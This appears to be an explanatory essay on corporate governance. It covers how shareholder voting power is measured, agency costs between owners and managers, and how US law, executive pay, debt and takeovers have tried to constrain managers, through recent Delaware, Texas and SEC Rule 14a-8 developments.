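Shareholders who vote without coordinating can cancel one another out. Suppose a million people hold equal parts of 99 per cent of the votes, and a united group holds the other 1 per cent. The million vote for or against a proposal as if each tossed a coin. Each has 0.000099 per cent of the votes, and the standard deviation of their net vote (votes for minus votes against) is the size of one holding times the square root of the number of holders:

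0.000099% × √1,000,000 = 0.099%, or about 0.1 per cent.

The small shareholders' votes nearly always split within 0.3 of a percentage point of a tie, so a group with 1 per cent of the votes decides the result if it votes together. The group would lose only if the other votes went against it by ten standard deviations by chance, which would practically never happen. Even a group with 0.3 per cent would win about 99.9 per cent of the time.

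A power index measures this kind of influence. The version Leech uses takes every possible combination of votes by the other shareholders and finds the fraction in which one holder's vote would change the result. If three people hold 49, 49 and 2 per cent of a company, any two make a majority. Each can change the result in half the cases, so the person with 2 per cent is as powerful as the others. Leech also considers one holder with 30 per cent facing seventy holders with 1 per cent each. The large holder can change the result in more than 99.9 per cent of cases, and each small holder in about one in 7,300. Holding 30 times as many shares as a small holder therefore gives the large holder more than 7,000 times as much voting power.

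Cubbin and Leech (1983), in *The Effect of Shareholding Dispersion on the Degree of Control*, applied this approach to British companies. They defined the "degree of control" as the probability that the largest shareholder is on the winning side if everyone else votes at random. For a holder with no influence it is one half, because she agrees with the result by chance half the time. If P is the holder's power index, the degree of control is (1 + P)/2. A 49 per cent holder in the three-person company has a power index of one half and a degree of control of three quarters, since she loses only when both of the others oppose her.

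This measure takes account of how the rest of the shares are divided, which a fixed threshold such as Means's 20 per cent does not. Zytnick's *Shareholder Voting Power* used a similar index for American public companies. Among largest shareholders with between 25 and 30 per cent, about two thirds could decide more than 80 per cent of possible votes, and nearly a third could decide more than 99 per cent. The size of the largest holding explained only about half of the variation in voting power, and adding the concentration of the other large holdings raised this to 84 per cent. A shareholder with 22 per cent whose opponents are scattered may have more power than one with 35 per cent who faces several large shareholders who vote together.

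But real shareholders read the same news and often the same advice, so their votes move together, unlike coin tosses. If each of the million small holders had a 51 per cent chance of voting against the united group, their votes against it would exceed their votes for it by an average of 1.98 per cent of the total, almost always enough to outweigh the group's own 1 per cent. Even a lean of about 50.5 to 49.5 would overturn the coin-tossing result.

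Low turnout makes the small group's position more secure. If nine in ten of the small holders don't vote, the rest would have to vote against the group by about 55 to 45 to defeat it. Zytnick reports that individual investors vote less often than institutions and are less likely to shift their votes in a contest.

Leech accepts that the model doesn't suit questions on which all shareholders agree. He thinks it is a reasonable approximation when a decision is so uncertain that shareholders have no strong reason to lean either way, for example when a successful retailer considers expanding abroad or two candidates for chief executive have similar records.

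A founder's family, an outside investor or any other united group could do just as well as the managers with the same votes. But the managers are already organised and can count on some shareholders to sign whatever they receive. If the managers hold 1 per cent of the votes and a quarter of the small holders sign the form unread, the managers start with about 26 per cent. Their opponents then need just over two thirds of the remaining votes for a majority.

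### Owners who want different things

Shareholders have more in common than most groups. As Leech points out, they need not fight over how to divide the profits, because each person's portion depends on how many shares they hold. But they can still disagree about how much risk to take and how soon they want their money. Some also have other interests in the company. An employee who owns a few shares may vote to keep her factory open even if closing it would raise the share price.

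When owners disagree about three or more options, there may be no answer to what the majority wants. Suppose a company has spare cash, and three groups each hold a third of the votes:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pay a dividend | Expand | Sell the company |
| B | Expand | Sell the company | Pay a dividend |
| C | Sell the company | Pay a dividend | Expand |

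Groups A and C prefer a dividend to expansion, A and B prefer expansion to a sale, and B and C prefer a sale to a dividend. Every option loses to one of the others by two to one. If the board wants to expand, it can first ask shareholders to choose between a sale and a dividend. The sale wins, and expansion then beats it. A board that wanted either of the other options could get it by changing the order, provided shareholders vote for what they prefer each time. In each case, the board could truthfully claim a two-thirds majority in the final vote.

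Disagreement among owners doesn't always help managers, though. Aghion and Tirole note that a manager may be able to play several superiors off against each other, but that if each has a veto, conflict between them makes it more likely that one will block his proposal. Owners who distrust one another may also investigate more, because they are less willing to rely on each other's advice. Dispersed shareholders seldom have individual vetoes, so disagreement in a large public company probably strengthens managers more often than it weakens them.

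### What does it cost the owners?

Managers who can do as they like may still run the company well, depending partly on who bears the loss when they don't. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, start with a manager who owns the whole company and so pays the full price of any comforts he buys with its money. If he sells some of his shares, he pays only part of the price. Each dollar the company spends on his comfort costs him 95 cents if he keeps 95 per cent of the shares, but only one cent if he keeps 1 per cent. Cheffins cites a 1955 study which found that, by 1950, at least three quarters of the chief executives and chairmen of large American companies owned less than 1 per cent of the voting stock.

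Suppose a $1 million refurbishment of the executive floor adds nothing to profits but is worth $30,000 to the chief executive. If he owns 1 per cent of the company, his share of the cost is $10,000, so he goes ahead. If he owns 5 per cent, his share is $50,000, so he doesn't. In general, a manager who owns a fraction s of the company will waste C dollars of its money on something worth v dollars to him whenever v is greater than sC.

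If the manager takes the money for himself, v equals C, so he gains unless he owns the whole company. Ma and Shleifer infer from this contrast that a modest shareholding or incentive pay can discourage wasteful comforts, but that only powerful and expensive incentives would discourage him from taking money. They say this is why Berle and Means looked to the law. Jensen and Meckling's model leaves out managers who can simply steal cash. They thought the most important conflict was probably over the manager's effort, which had also worried Smith, and especially over his effort to find new ventures.

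Jensen and Meckling define agency cost as the sum of what the principal spends on watching the agent, what the agent spends on guaranteeing his good behaviour, and the loss that remains because the agent's decisions still differ from those best for the principal. If these come to $2 million, $1 million and $5 million, the agency cost is $8 million. Even careful owners may accept the $5 million loss if another $2 million of auditing would reduce it by only $1 million.

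The person who sells the shares may bear this cost. Suppose a founder owns all of a company worth $10 million and offers 40 per cent to outsiders. They expect him to spend more of the company's money on himself after the sale, which would reduce its value to $9.5 million, so they pay $3.8 million instead of $4 million. His remaining 60 per cent is worth $5.7 million, which leaves him with $9.5 million in total. He therefore bears the whole $500,000 loss, although he also enjoys what the extra spending buys. This gives him a reason to offer audits or limits on his own spending before he sells.

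In Jensen and Meckling's model, outside shares carry no votes, so the investors who hold them have no control. They still get what they paid for, because they correctly predicted how the manager would behave. If he is more wasteful than they expected, they bear a large part of the unexpected loss and can't vote to remove him.

### Losing control and losing out

Losing control of a company is a different problem from having managers whose interests diverge from the owner's, and an owner can have either problem without the other. A shareholder with no say may still do well if the managers happen to want what she wants. A shareholder who owns 60 per cent of the company and checks every payment can keep firm control of a manager who would rob her if he could, but the checking takes time and she has to pay auditors even if he never takes anything.

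Aghion and Tirole's model represents the two problems separately. The probabilities E and e determine how often the manager gets his way. Another number, which they call congruence, measures how much of the value of the owner's favourite project she can expect from the manager's favourite. The manager also works less hard at finding projects if he expects the owner to overrule him. Suppose her favourite project is worth $100 million to her. When she is informed 10 per cent of the time, he is informed 90 per cent of the time, but when she raises her figure to 50 per cent, his falls to 50 per cent. Her expected gain, before the cost of her own effort, is then:

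| Value to her of the manager's favourite | She is informed 10% of the time | She is informed 50% of the time |
|---|---:|---:|
| $90 million | $82.9 million | $72.5 million |
| $20 million | $26.2 million | $55.0 million |

The manager's choice prevails 81 per cent of the time in the middle column and 25 per cent in the right-hand column. When their interests are close, the owner does better with less control because the manager finds more good projects, but she does better with more control when their interests are far apart.

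This may help explain why studies of company performance have found little effect from the type of control. Leech and Leahy (1991), in *Ownership Structure, Control Type Classifications and the Performance of Large British Companies*, tested whether the type of control affected profits, growth, market valuation or directors' pay at 470 listed companies. They found no clear evidence for theories that managers pursue their own aims when owners don't control them. The managers' interests may have been close to the shareholders', or something other than shareholders' votes may have constrained them.

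But an owner without control depends heavily on the manager's interests staying close to hers. If the value to her of his favourite project fell from $90 million to $20 million while she was still informed only 10 per cent of the time, her expected gain would fall by almost $57 million. She would also find this hard to notice, because she would still approve most of his proposals without knowing the alternatives.

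## How did the law try to protect shareholders?

Shareholders can't watch managers closely, so Congress, courts and stock exchanges have made rules to help them. Some rules give shareholders information, others let them propose or veto changes, and others let them sue once something has gone wrong. But American lawyers disagreed from the start about whether managers should serve shareholders alone.

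### The Berle–Dodd debate

Berle argued in *Corporate Powers as Powers in Trust* (1931) that managers could use their powers only for the benefit of all shareholders, in proportion to their holdings. He wanted courts to check, for every corporate act, whether the managers had the legal power to do it and whether they had used that power fairly. Suppose a company has 1,000 shares worth $100 each, and its charter lets the directors issue new shares at any price. If they sell 1,000 more to a friend for $20 each, every share will be worth $60. The directors had the legal power to make the sale, but they used it unfairly because the existing shareholders lost $40 a share to the friend.

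Merrick Dodd, a Harvard law professor, replied in *For Whom Are Corporate Managers Trustees?* (1932). Like Berle, he wanted to stop managers from enriching themselves, but he thought the public was coming to see companies as having a social service to perform as well as profits to make. Managers could then properly consider employees and customers too. Berle answered that nobody had yet offered a clear and enforceable set of duties to these other groups. He thought that until somebody did, weakening the duty to shareholders would leave managers answerable to no one.

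This reply seems to conflict with the book that Berle published with Means the same year, in which they preferred that companies serve the whole community. But they also wrote that shareholders had to give way only once the community had accepted a definite programme. Berle and Dodd seem to have disagreed less about the goal than about what managers should do until such a programme existed.

Berle later partly conceded the argument. In 1953 a New Jersey court let a manufacturer, A. P. Smith, give $1,500 to Princeton University over some shareholders' objections. The next year Berle wrote in *The 20th Century Capitalist Revolution* that his dispute with Dodd had ended in Dodd's favour, at least for the time being. In 1959 he added that this described what courts and companies were doing, but that he was not convinced it was right.

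Berle's original objection, that a broader duty may just give managers more discretion, is still a good one. A manager who must serve only shareholders needs a reason to keep an unprofitable factory open, while one who may also serve employees or the local town can defend either keeping it open or closing it. Dodd's view might have led managers to treat employees better, but it gave employees no vote and no right to sue.

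### Does disclosure help?

The Securities Act of 1933 requires a company that sells new securities to the public to publish its accounts and other important facts. Buyers can sue if these statements are false. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that enforces both laws. It also requires companies listed on stock exchanges to report regularly. Their directors and senior officers must report trades in their own company's shares and give the company any profit on shares they buy and sell within six months.

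Disclosure rules give shareholders information, and a remedy if it is false. But the SEC can't stop a company from making a foolish investment that it has described honestly. Disclosure also helps small shareholders become informed, but they still have hardly any votes with which to act on what they learn.

George Stigler doubted that even the information helped investors much. In *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets* (1964), he compared how large new share issues from the 1920s and from 1949 to 1955 performed relative to the whole market. In both periods, buyers lost about a fifth of their money relative to the market in the first year. The later issues did somewhat better after that, but Stigler thought the improvement was too small and uncertain to credit the SEC with much. Defenders of the SEC disputed his data and argued that the same figures showed it had succeeded. A depression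 and a world war separated the two periods, so comparing them could show little about the SEC's effect.

In *Required Disclosure and the Stock Market* (1973), George Benston compared two groups of New York Stock Exchange companies under the same market conditions. About 62 per cent of the companies he studied had already published their sales figures before the 1934 Act, and the rest had not. If compulsory disclosure gave investors valuable information, the second group's share prices should have reacted more. Benston found no clear difference. But both groups came under the same new rules on fraud and insiders' trades, so his test could detect only the effect of publishing a little more in the accounts.

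Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen found a better comparison in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (2006). In 1964 Congress extended the disclosure rules to larger companies whose shares traded through dealers instead of on an exchange. Companies on the exchanges already had to comply, so the change barely affected them. Between the first proposal and the date the law took effect, shares in the most affected companies gained between 11.5 and 22.1 per cent more than shares in similar listed companies. Something else might have caused the difference over such a long period. But the affected shares also rose by about 3.5 per cent in the few weeks around each company's announcement that it had begun to comply, and a rise in so short a period is less likely to have another cause.

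Greenstone and his colleagues could not tell how much of the gain came at the expense of insiders. If a manager stops diverting $1 million a year because he now has to publish audited accounts, the shareholders gain that money even if the business does no better, but they have no more say over the business than before.

### A way to propose

The 1934 Act also let the SEC regulate how companies ask for proxies. Managers have to tell shareholders what they are voting on and can't mislead them about it. In 1942 the SEC adopted the predecessor of Rule 14a-8, which lets a shareholder put a proposal in the company's own proxy materials, so that the company pays to send it to all shareholders. A person who has held $2,000 of shares for three years, or $25,000 for one year, can submit a proposal of up to 500 words.

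Under Rule 14a-8, companies can leave out a shareholder proposal on any of 13 grounds, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *In A Historic Change, SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8* (2026). One ground covers the company's ordinary business, so a shareholder in a carmaker probably could not use the rule to stop the closure of one factory. Most proposals are also advisory, so the board can refuse to carry one out even if 70 per cent of the votes support it. The directors may then worry about re-election.

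Even advisory votes can benefit shareholders. In *The Vote Is Cast* (2012), Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe compared governance proposals that narrowly passed with ones that narrowly failed. A company where 51 per cent of votes supported a proposal is probably much like one where 49 per cent did, so the difference in outcome is largely luck. On the day of the vote, shares in the companies that narrowly passed a proposal gained about 1.3 per cent relative to shares in the others. Passing a proposal only makes the board more likely to adopt it, so they estimated that adoption itself raised the company's value by more, about 2.8 per cent.

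This is good evidence about governance proposals that divide shareholders evenly, but not about proposals on climate change or politics, or those that most shareholders reject. Some of the governance proposals also aimed to remove takeover defences, so investors may have welcomed the prospect of a buyer as much as shareholders' influence.

### What happens when shareholders sue?

Directors and officers owe fiduciary duties of care and loyalty, which require them to inform themselves before they decide and to put the company's interests ahead of their own. Shareholders can enforce these duties through derivative suits, which they bring on the company's behalf. These suits mainly provide a remedy after harm has occurred, although a court can sometimes block a deal in advance.

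The business judgment rule limits this remedy. Judges presume that directors acted in good faith and on adequate information, and normally refuse to reconsider whether a decision was wise. In *Shlensky v Wrigley* (1968), a minority shareholder in the Chicago Cubs baseball team sued because its president, Philip Wrigley, would not install lights for night games. The shareholder argued that night games would earn more, and that Wrigley cared more about the neighbourhood and keeping baseball a daytime sport than about profit. An Illinois court dismissed the case without deciding whether lights would pay, because the shareholder had not alleged fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest.

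The rule may well be in shareholders' interests. A project with a 60 per cent chance of earning $100 million and a 40 per cent chance of losing $50 million gains $40 million on average, which makes it a good bet for shareholders who own many companies. But a director who had to pay for the loss himself would turn it down. Judges also have less experience than directors of running businesses, and they see a decision only after it has gone badly.

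Courts are much stricter when someone stands on both sides of a deal. If a controlling shareholder sells property to the company, Delaware judges have traditionally made him prove that both the process and the price were entirely fair. A director will probably have to repay $50 million that he secretly paid himself, but probably not $50 million that the company lost on his bad idea.

Free riding affects lawsuits too. Any money from a derivative suit goes to the company, so if a company with 491 million shares recovers $50 million, a person with 100 shares gains about $10. Lawyers often find and run these cases in return for a fee. The fee gives them enough at stake to pursue a thief, but it also encourages some weak suits, because a company may pay to settle a claim it would probably have defeated.

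### Independent directors and votes on pay

Independent directors, who have no job or major business relationship with the company, can act before any harm is done. Gordon's *The Rise of Independent Directors in the United States* (2007) estimates that they filled about 20 per cent of board seats at large public companies in 1950 and about 75 per cent by 2005. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, under which listed companies must have an audit committee made up entirely of independent directors. This committee hires and oversees the outside accountants. The main stock exchanges also began to require an independent majority on most boards.

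These rules change who exercises the board's powers but give shareholders no new power to propose or veto anything. The hope is that outsiders will use the board's powers more loyally, but a loyal outsider can still know too little. Enron already had a board made up mostly of outsiders, and an accounting scholar who had been dean of Stanford's business school chaired its audit committee.

The evidence on whether independent boards improve company performance is mixed. In *The Non-Correlation Between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (2002), Bhagat and Black studied 934 large American companies and found that those with more independent boards did no better. *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (2010), by Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, examined companies that had to add outside directors under the new rules. Performance improved where outsiders could easily learn about the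 business and worsened where this was difficult. This fits Aghion and Tirole's model, in which an uninformed superior mostly approves what the manager recommends.

Since 2011, American public companies have also had to hold a shareholder vote on executive pay at least once every three years. The vote is only advisory, so when 55 per cent of votes at Citigroup went against its executives' pay in 2012, the board had no legal obligation to change anything.

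Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe also studied close votes on whether to introduce these pay votes, before Congress made them compulsory. In *Say Pays!* (2016), they estimated that introducing pay votes raised a company's market value by about 5 per cent but hardly changed the amount or form of executive pay. They suggest that executives treat the vote as a test of confidence and work harder to pass it. If so, the votes gave shareholders some influence over performance but little over pay. The effect might be smaller at companies that hold the vote only because Congress requires it.

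### How Delaware and Texas changed the rules

Legislatures can also take protections away. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. In 2024 the state's Supreme Court held in *In re Match Group* that a deal between a company and its controlling shareholder would get the lenient business judgment rule only if a committee of independent directors and a majority of the other shareholders both approved it. In March 2025 the legislature passed Senate Bill 21, which made either approval enough unless the controller is buying the other shareholders out. A controller can now usually rely on the committee, so he has less reason to offer small shareholders a veto.

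Supporters of SB 21 wanted predictability. Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) describes uncertainty among companies after *Match* and similar rulings widened court review of deals involving controlling shareholders. Delaware legislators also had to consider that companies might leave for other states, as Tesla did after a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds SB 21!* (2026) says the legislature meant to counter the idea of such an exodus, and notes that SB 21 also limited shareholders' demands to inspect company records. That limit makes it harder for shareholders to find evidence of wrongdoing before they sue.

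Academic critics argued that SB 21 unconstitutionally limited the powers of Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears most of these cases. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group* on 27 February 2026. Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* reports that the court also upheld applying the law to claims that arose before it passed. Larkin, Micheletti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* that if a deal meets the new conditions, directors and controllers face neither damages nor a court order undoing it.

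Clearway's lawyers argued that SB 21 did not "extinguish fiduciary duty claims" but only set out how courts should judge them, according to Insurance Journal's *Delaware High Court Upholds Elon Musk-Led Overhaul of State's Business Law* (2026). That is formally true, but a right to sue protects shareholders less if the defendant can defeat the claim by showing that a committee approved the deal. How much small shareholders lose may depend on whether committee members bargain hard or are unwilling to offend the controller.

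The Texas Legislature went further in Senate Bill 29 (2025), which wrote the business judgment rule into statute for listed companies incorporated in the state. A shareholder must now overcome the presumption in the directors' favour and prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers. A company can also set a minimum shareholding, of up to 3 per cent, for bringing a derivative suit.

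Southwest Airlines adopted the full 3 per cent threshold two days after the law took effect, according to The Texas Lawbook. Vladimir Gusinsky, who had filed more than 30 shareholder suits, then sued its directors for ending the airline's free baggage policy. Gibson Dunn's *Federal Court Enforces Texas SB 29 To Bar Derivative Suits* (2026) says he owned 100 of about 491 million shares, although The Texas Lawbook gives 200. A federal court dismissed his case in March 2026. He would have needed about 14.7 million shares to meet the threshold. Shareholders can combine their holdings under the statute, but reaching that number would take about 147,000 people with 100 shares each.

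Gibson Dunn, which filed a brief for the US Chamber of Commerce in the case, argues that such thresholds protect companies and their shareholders from the cost of meritless suits by people with almost nothing at stake. Gusinsky's suit illustrates this argument well, since courts leave decisions like baggage fees to directors anyway. But the threshold would also have stopped him from bringing a derivative suit if he had accused a director of stealing, though prosecutors, regulators or a very large shareholder might still have acted.

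A second Texas law, Senate Bill 1057, lets eligible companies accept proposals only from shareholders who hold at least $1 million or 3 per cent of the voting shares. *Shareholder Proposals* (2025) notes that this includes proposals made under the federal rule, whose lowest threshold is one five-hundredth of $1 million. The law took effect on 1 September 2025, according to Fenwick's *Texas Adopts Law Permitting Limits on Shareholder Proposals* (2025).

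### The SEC turns against its own rule

In 2022 the SEC proposed making it harder for companies to exclude shareholder proposals. In *Statement On Proposed Amendments To Rule 14a-8*, Gensler (2022), then the SEC's chairman, supported narrowing three of the 13 grounds for exclusion and called the right to make proposals part of "shareholder democracy". In 2026, under Paul Atkins, the SEC proposed abolishing Rule 14a-8.

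Companies that wanted to leave out a shareholder proposal had usually asked the SEC's staff to confirm that it would not object. In November 2025, as a first step, the staff stopped judging most of these requests and began to accept the company's own statement that it had a reason. The staff extended this policy indefinitely in August 2026, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8*.

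Shareholders submitted 627 proposals in the 2026 season, 19 per cent fewer than the year before, according to A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026). Companies put 398 of them to a vote, a slightly higher proportion than in 2025, so they don't seem to have made wholesale use of their new freedom to exclude proposals. But shareholders who disagreed with an exclusion had to go to court, and they filed six suits. AT&T agreed to include a proposal on workforce data soon after several New York pension funds sued, but a person with $2,000 of shares probably could not have afforded a lawsuit.

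On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8. Its main argument is that the rule exceeds the powers that Congress gave the agency and intrudes on state law (SEC, 2026). It says the rule's age does not justify keeping it, because "longevity is not a substitute for legal authority" (quoted in The National Law Review's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Rule 14a-8*). A&O Shearman is startled by the claim that the SEC lacks authority for the rule, because if that is true now, it was presumably true for many of the decades in which the SEC enforced it.

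The SEC also thinks the rule costs too much for what it achieves. Atkins complained that one individual was behind about 41 per cent of the proposals voted on in the 2025–26 season, and that only 8 per cent of that person's proposals won a majority. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime* reports that he called this the "tyranny of the minority". That is a strong term for advisory votes that mostly fail, although every company involved still had to deal with them.

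According to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescission Of Rule 14a-8* (2026), the SEC also objects that shareholders often withdraw their proposals after compromising with managers, which it says suggests that they use the rule as a bargaining tool. Such bargaining may be inconsistent with the rule's original purpose, but it is also some of the best evidence that the rule gives small shareholders influence.

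Opposition has come from the left and the right. New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, who oversees the state's retirement funds, said the change would let managers shield themselves from accountability, according to The Straits Times' *US SEC proposes to end shareholder vote oversight, a blow to reformers*. The conservative activists quoted in the National Center for Public Policy Research's *SEC's Short-Sighted Shareholder Proposal Move Could Lock In Left's Corporate Gains* (2026) also fear that it would strengthen managers, and that they themselves could no longer challenge what left-wing activists have already won.

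The campaigner McRitchie (2026), in *Lobby Day*, objects that the SEC estimated the savings at about $39.6 million a year but put no dollar value on any benefit. He cites the 1.3 per cent gain found by Cuñat and colleagues, which would be worth $130 million to a single $10 billion company, more than three times the annual saving for the whole country. Most proposals fail and many have nothing to do with governance, so the average proposal is probably worth far less. The SEC should still have tried to estimate the benefit.

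Without the rule, a shareholder whose state and company gave her no similar right would have to send out her own proxy materials. A second proposed change would make her less likely to win that way. At present, if she asks enough shareholders for their votes, managers can't use the proxies they hold to vote on a proposal they left off their own card. Under the change they could, unless the shareholder who gave the proxy had ticked a box to forbid it. If 40 per cent of the votes supported her proposal and another 45 per cent came in on management's card with the box unticked, managers could use that 45 per cent to defeat it, even if most of those shareholders had never noticed it.

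Public comments closed on 20 November 2026. In *SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8 And Streamline Proxy Solicitation Procedural Requirements* (2026), Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner thinks the SEC will probably adopt the changes, since Republican appointees now hold all its filled seats, but expects legal challenges. A&O Shearman doubts that a final decision will affect the 2027 proxy season.

### Did the law restore control or limit theft?

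The law mainly limited theft. Dyck and Zingales (*Private Benefits of Control*, 2004) used 393 sales of controlling blocks in 39 countries to measure what control is worth to the person who has it. If a buyer pays $14 a share for a controlling block while ordinary shares trade at $10, he presumably expects to get something from control that other shareholders won't receive. This extra value averaged about 14 per cent of the value of the company's shares, but it was around 65 per cent in Brazil and only about 1 per cent in the United States. It tended to be lower in countries with better accounting rules and stronger legal rights for small shareholders. Those countries also tended to have higher newspaper circulation and better tax enforcement, so securities and company law may deserve only part of the credit.

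The law did much less to let shareholders decide what companies do. Shareholder proposals and votes on executive pay give them some influence, but boards can usually ignore the results, and courts deliberately stay out of honest business decisions. A shareholder in the carmaker still has no say in whether the factory closes, though she can now read audited accounts showing what the closure cost. She may also be able to sue if a director took a bribe from the buyer of the site, provided her state and the company's bylaws still let someone with so few shares bring the case.

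## How did pay, debt and takeovers discipline managers?

A shareholder who has too few votes to remove a bad manager can still sell her shares to someone who is gathering enough votes to do so. Henry Manne, an American law professor, built a theory on this in *Mergers and the Market for Corporate Control* (1965). According to *Manne, Mergers, and the Market for Corporate Control* (McChesney, 1999), economists and lawyers at the time studied mergers mainly as a threat to competition. Manne argued that many mergers happened because control of a badly run company is valuable. Poor management lowers the share price, which makes the company cheaper for anyone who thinks they can run it better. He thought this competition to buy control gave small shareholders "both power and protection" in proportion to their interest in the company.

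Jensen and Meckling's 1976 paper on agency costs made private remedies central to the subject. These included takeovers, incentive pay, supervision by lenders and the need to return to investors for more money. Ma and Shleifer point out that the paper gave the state no role and mentioned Berle and Means only once, as "popularizers". Michael Jensen spent the next thirty years promoting such remedies and changed his mind about several of them.

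### Paying managers in shares

The simplest remedy is to make the manager a part-owner. Jensen and Murphy (1990), in *Performance Pay and Top-Management Incentives*, estimated that an American chief executive's wealth rose or fell by $3.25 for every $1,000 that shareholders gained or lost, counting salary, options, shareholdings and the risk of dismissal. A chief executive who wasted $10 million of the shareholders' money would therefore lose only about $32,500.

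This figure may make incentives look weaker than they were. Ma and Shleifer imagine a chief executive who owns 5 per cent of a $1 billion company and has no other wealth. If he puts $100 million into a worthless project, he loses only $5 million, but that is a tenth of everything he has. He would think this worthwhile only if he greatly enjoyed running a bigger company. Incentives also grew stronger over time. *Are CEOs Really Paid Like Bureaucrats?* (Hall and Liebman, 1997) found that by 1994 the link between chief executives' wealth and company performance was between two and nearly seven times as strong as in 1980, largely because boards granted more stock options and existing holdings rose in value.

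A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed now. If a manager has an option to buy at $60 and the share price rises to $100, he makes $40. If it falls to $20, he doesn't use the option and loses nothing. Options can therefore make a gamble attractive to managers even when it is bad for shareholders. Suppose the shares trade at $60 and a project has an even chance of taking them to $100 or to zero. On average, the shareholders lose $10 a share and the manager gains $20 an option. Jensen later wanted executives to pay for their options, according to The New York Times (2007). In his example, an executive would pay $10 for an option to buy at $100, and would make nothing if the shares rose only to $110.

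The board sets executives' pay, and managers may influence the board. Bebchuk and Fried argue that executive pay is therefore partly a product of the agency problem it is meant to solve. Ma and Shleifer note that share-based pay often came on top of executives' salaries, although Jensen and Murphy had recommended it as a substitute.

Giving managers more shares can also make them harder to remove. In *Management Ownership and Market Valuation*, Morck, Shleifer and Vishny (1988) compared the directors' combined shareholding with Tobin's Q at 371 of the largest American industrial companies. Tobin's Q is a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its physical assets. Q averaged 0.85 in their sample. It rose by about 0.3 as the directors' stake increased from zero to 5 per cent, fell by about the same amount between 5 and 25 per cent, and rose again slowly above 25 per cent.

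Their explanation is that a larger stake makes directors care more about the share price but also gives them votes they can use to keep their jobs. They cite an earlier finding that no company whose insiders held more than 30 per cent had ever fallen to a hostile takeover. The turning points of 5 and 25 per cent are less certain, because Morck and his colleagues chose them mainly because they fitted the data well. The study also compares different companies in a single year, so it can't show what would happen if one company gave its directors more shares.

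### Debt that forces cash out

By 1986 Jensen was more worried about managers who made their companies too big. *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (Jensen 1986) defines free cash flow as the cash left after a company has paid for every project worth more than it costs. Shareholders would be better off receiving this money, but managers have reasons to keep it, since larger companies bring them more power and usually more pay.

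Consider a company with $300 million of free cash flow a year, whose managers spend it on projects worth 60 cents for each dollar they cost. The shareholders lose $120 million a year. Now suppose the company borrows $3 billion at 8 per cent and uses the money to buy back shares. The shareholders get $3 billion at once, and the company owes $240 million a year in interest, which leaves the managers only $60 million a year to waste. If the managers promised a higher dividend instead, they could cut it later, but if the company doesn't pay its interest, its lenders can take it to a bankruptcy court.

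Jensen's main example was the oil industry. Oil prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, which gave the companies a lot of cash just as falling consumption meant the industry needed to shrink. They kept exploring anyway, although analysts estimated that each dollar spent on exploration produced oil worth from less than 60 cents to 90 cents. They also bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil bought a retailer, and Exxon bought a maker of office equipment. Phillips and Unocal borrowed, bought back shares and cut exploration only when other investors threatened to take them over. Arco made similar changes voluntarily. Together, the changes at the three companies raised the value of their shareholders' investments by $6.6 billion.

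Share prices generally fitted the theory. Studies that Jensen summarised found that when companies gave shareholders debt in exchange for their ordinary shares, the share price rose by about 22 per cent in two days, and when they did the reverse it fell by about 10 per cent. Jensen accepted that tax savings explain part of this. Investors may also have taken a buyback as a sign that managers thought the shares were cheap.

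Debt can also ruin a sound company that has one bad year. Jensen did not recommend it for every company, because a fast-growing firm with plenty of good projects has no free cash flow to waste and already has to persuade investors whenever it needs more money.

### A bid at 80

If a company's 100 million shares trade at $60 because its managers are poor, but would be worth $100 under better ones, a bidder can offer every shareholder $80. If they all accept, they make $20 a share, or $2 billion in total. The bidder pays $8 billion for a company he expects to be worth $10 billion, uses his new votes to replace the board, and makes $2 billion less his costs. When the managers oppose such an offer, people call it a hostile takeover. Each of the million small shareholders only has to compare $80 with $60, so nobody has to organise them or teach them about the business.

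But a shareholder who is sure that the bid will succeed can do better by keeping her shares, which will soon be worth $100. If everyone reasons this way, nobody sells and the bid fails. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart described this free-rider problem in *Takeover Bids, the Free-Rider Problem, and the Theory of the Corporation* (1980). The bidder can get round it by quietly buying some shares first. If he already has 10 million shares bought at $60, he makes $400 million on them even if he has to pay $100 for all the others. He may also be able to force the remaining shareholders to sell at the offer price once he has a majority, so that they gain nothing by holding out.

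The threat of a takeover bid can discipline managers who never receive one, but it leaves them some slack. Say a company's shares would be worth $100 each if it were run well. A bidder who has to offer $20 above the market price and spend another $5 a share on banks and lawyers loses money once the shares trade above $75. The managers can therefore run the company at three quarters of its potential value without much fear of a bid. The threat also depends on the share price reflecting how well they manage, which Manne called a fundamental premise of his theory.

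During the 1980s takeovers became a threat to even very large companies. In *The Free Cash Flow Theory of Takeovers*, Jensen counted only seven deals worth over $1 billion before 1980, but 63 in 1985 and 1986. According to Ma and Shleifer, 143 companies (28 per cent) on the Fortune 500 list of the largest American industrial companies lost their independence over the decade.

Not all of these takeovers were meant to remove bad managers. In a separate study of takeover targets, Morck, Shleifer and Vishny found that takeovers meant to discipline managers were more often hostile, while those meant to combine two businesses were more often friendly. Hostile bidders tended to choose companies whose officers owned few shares and did not come from the founding family, where Berle and Means would have expected trouble.

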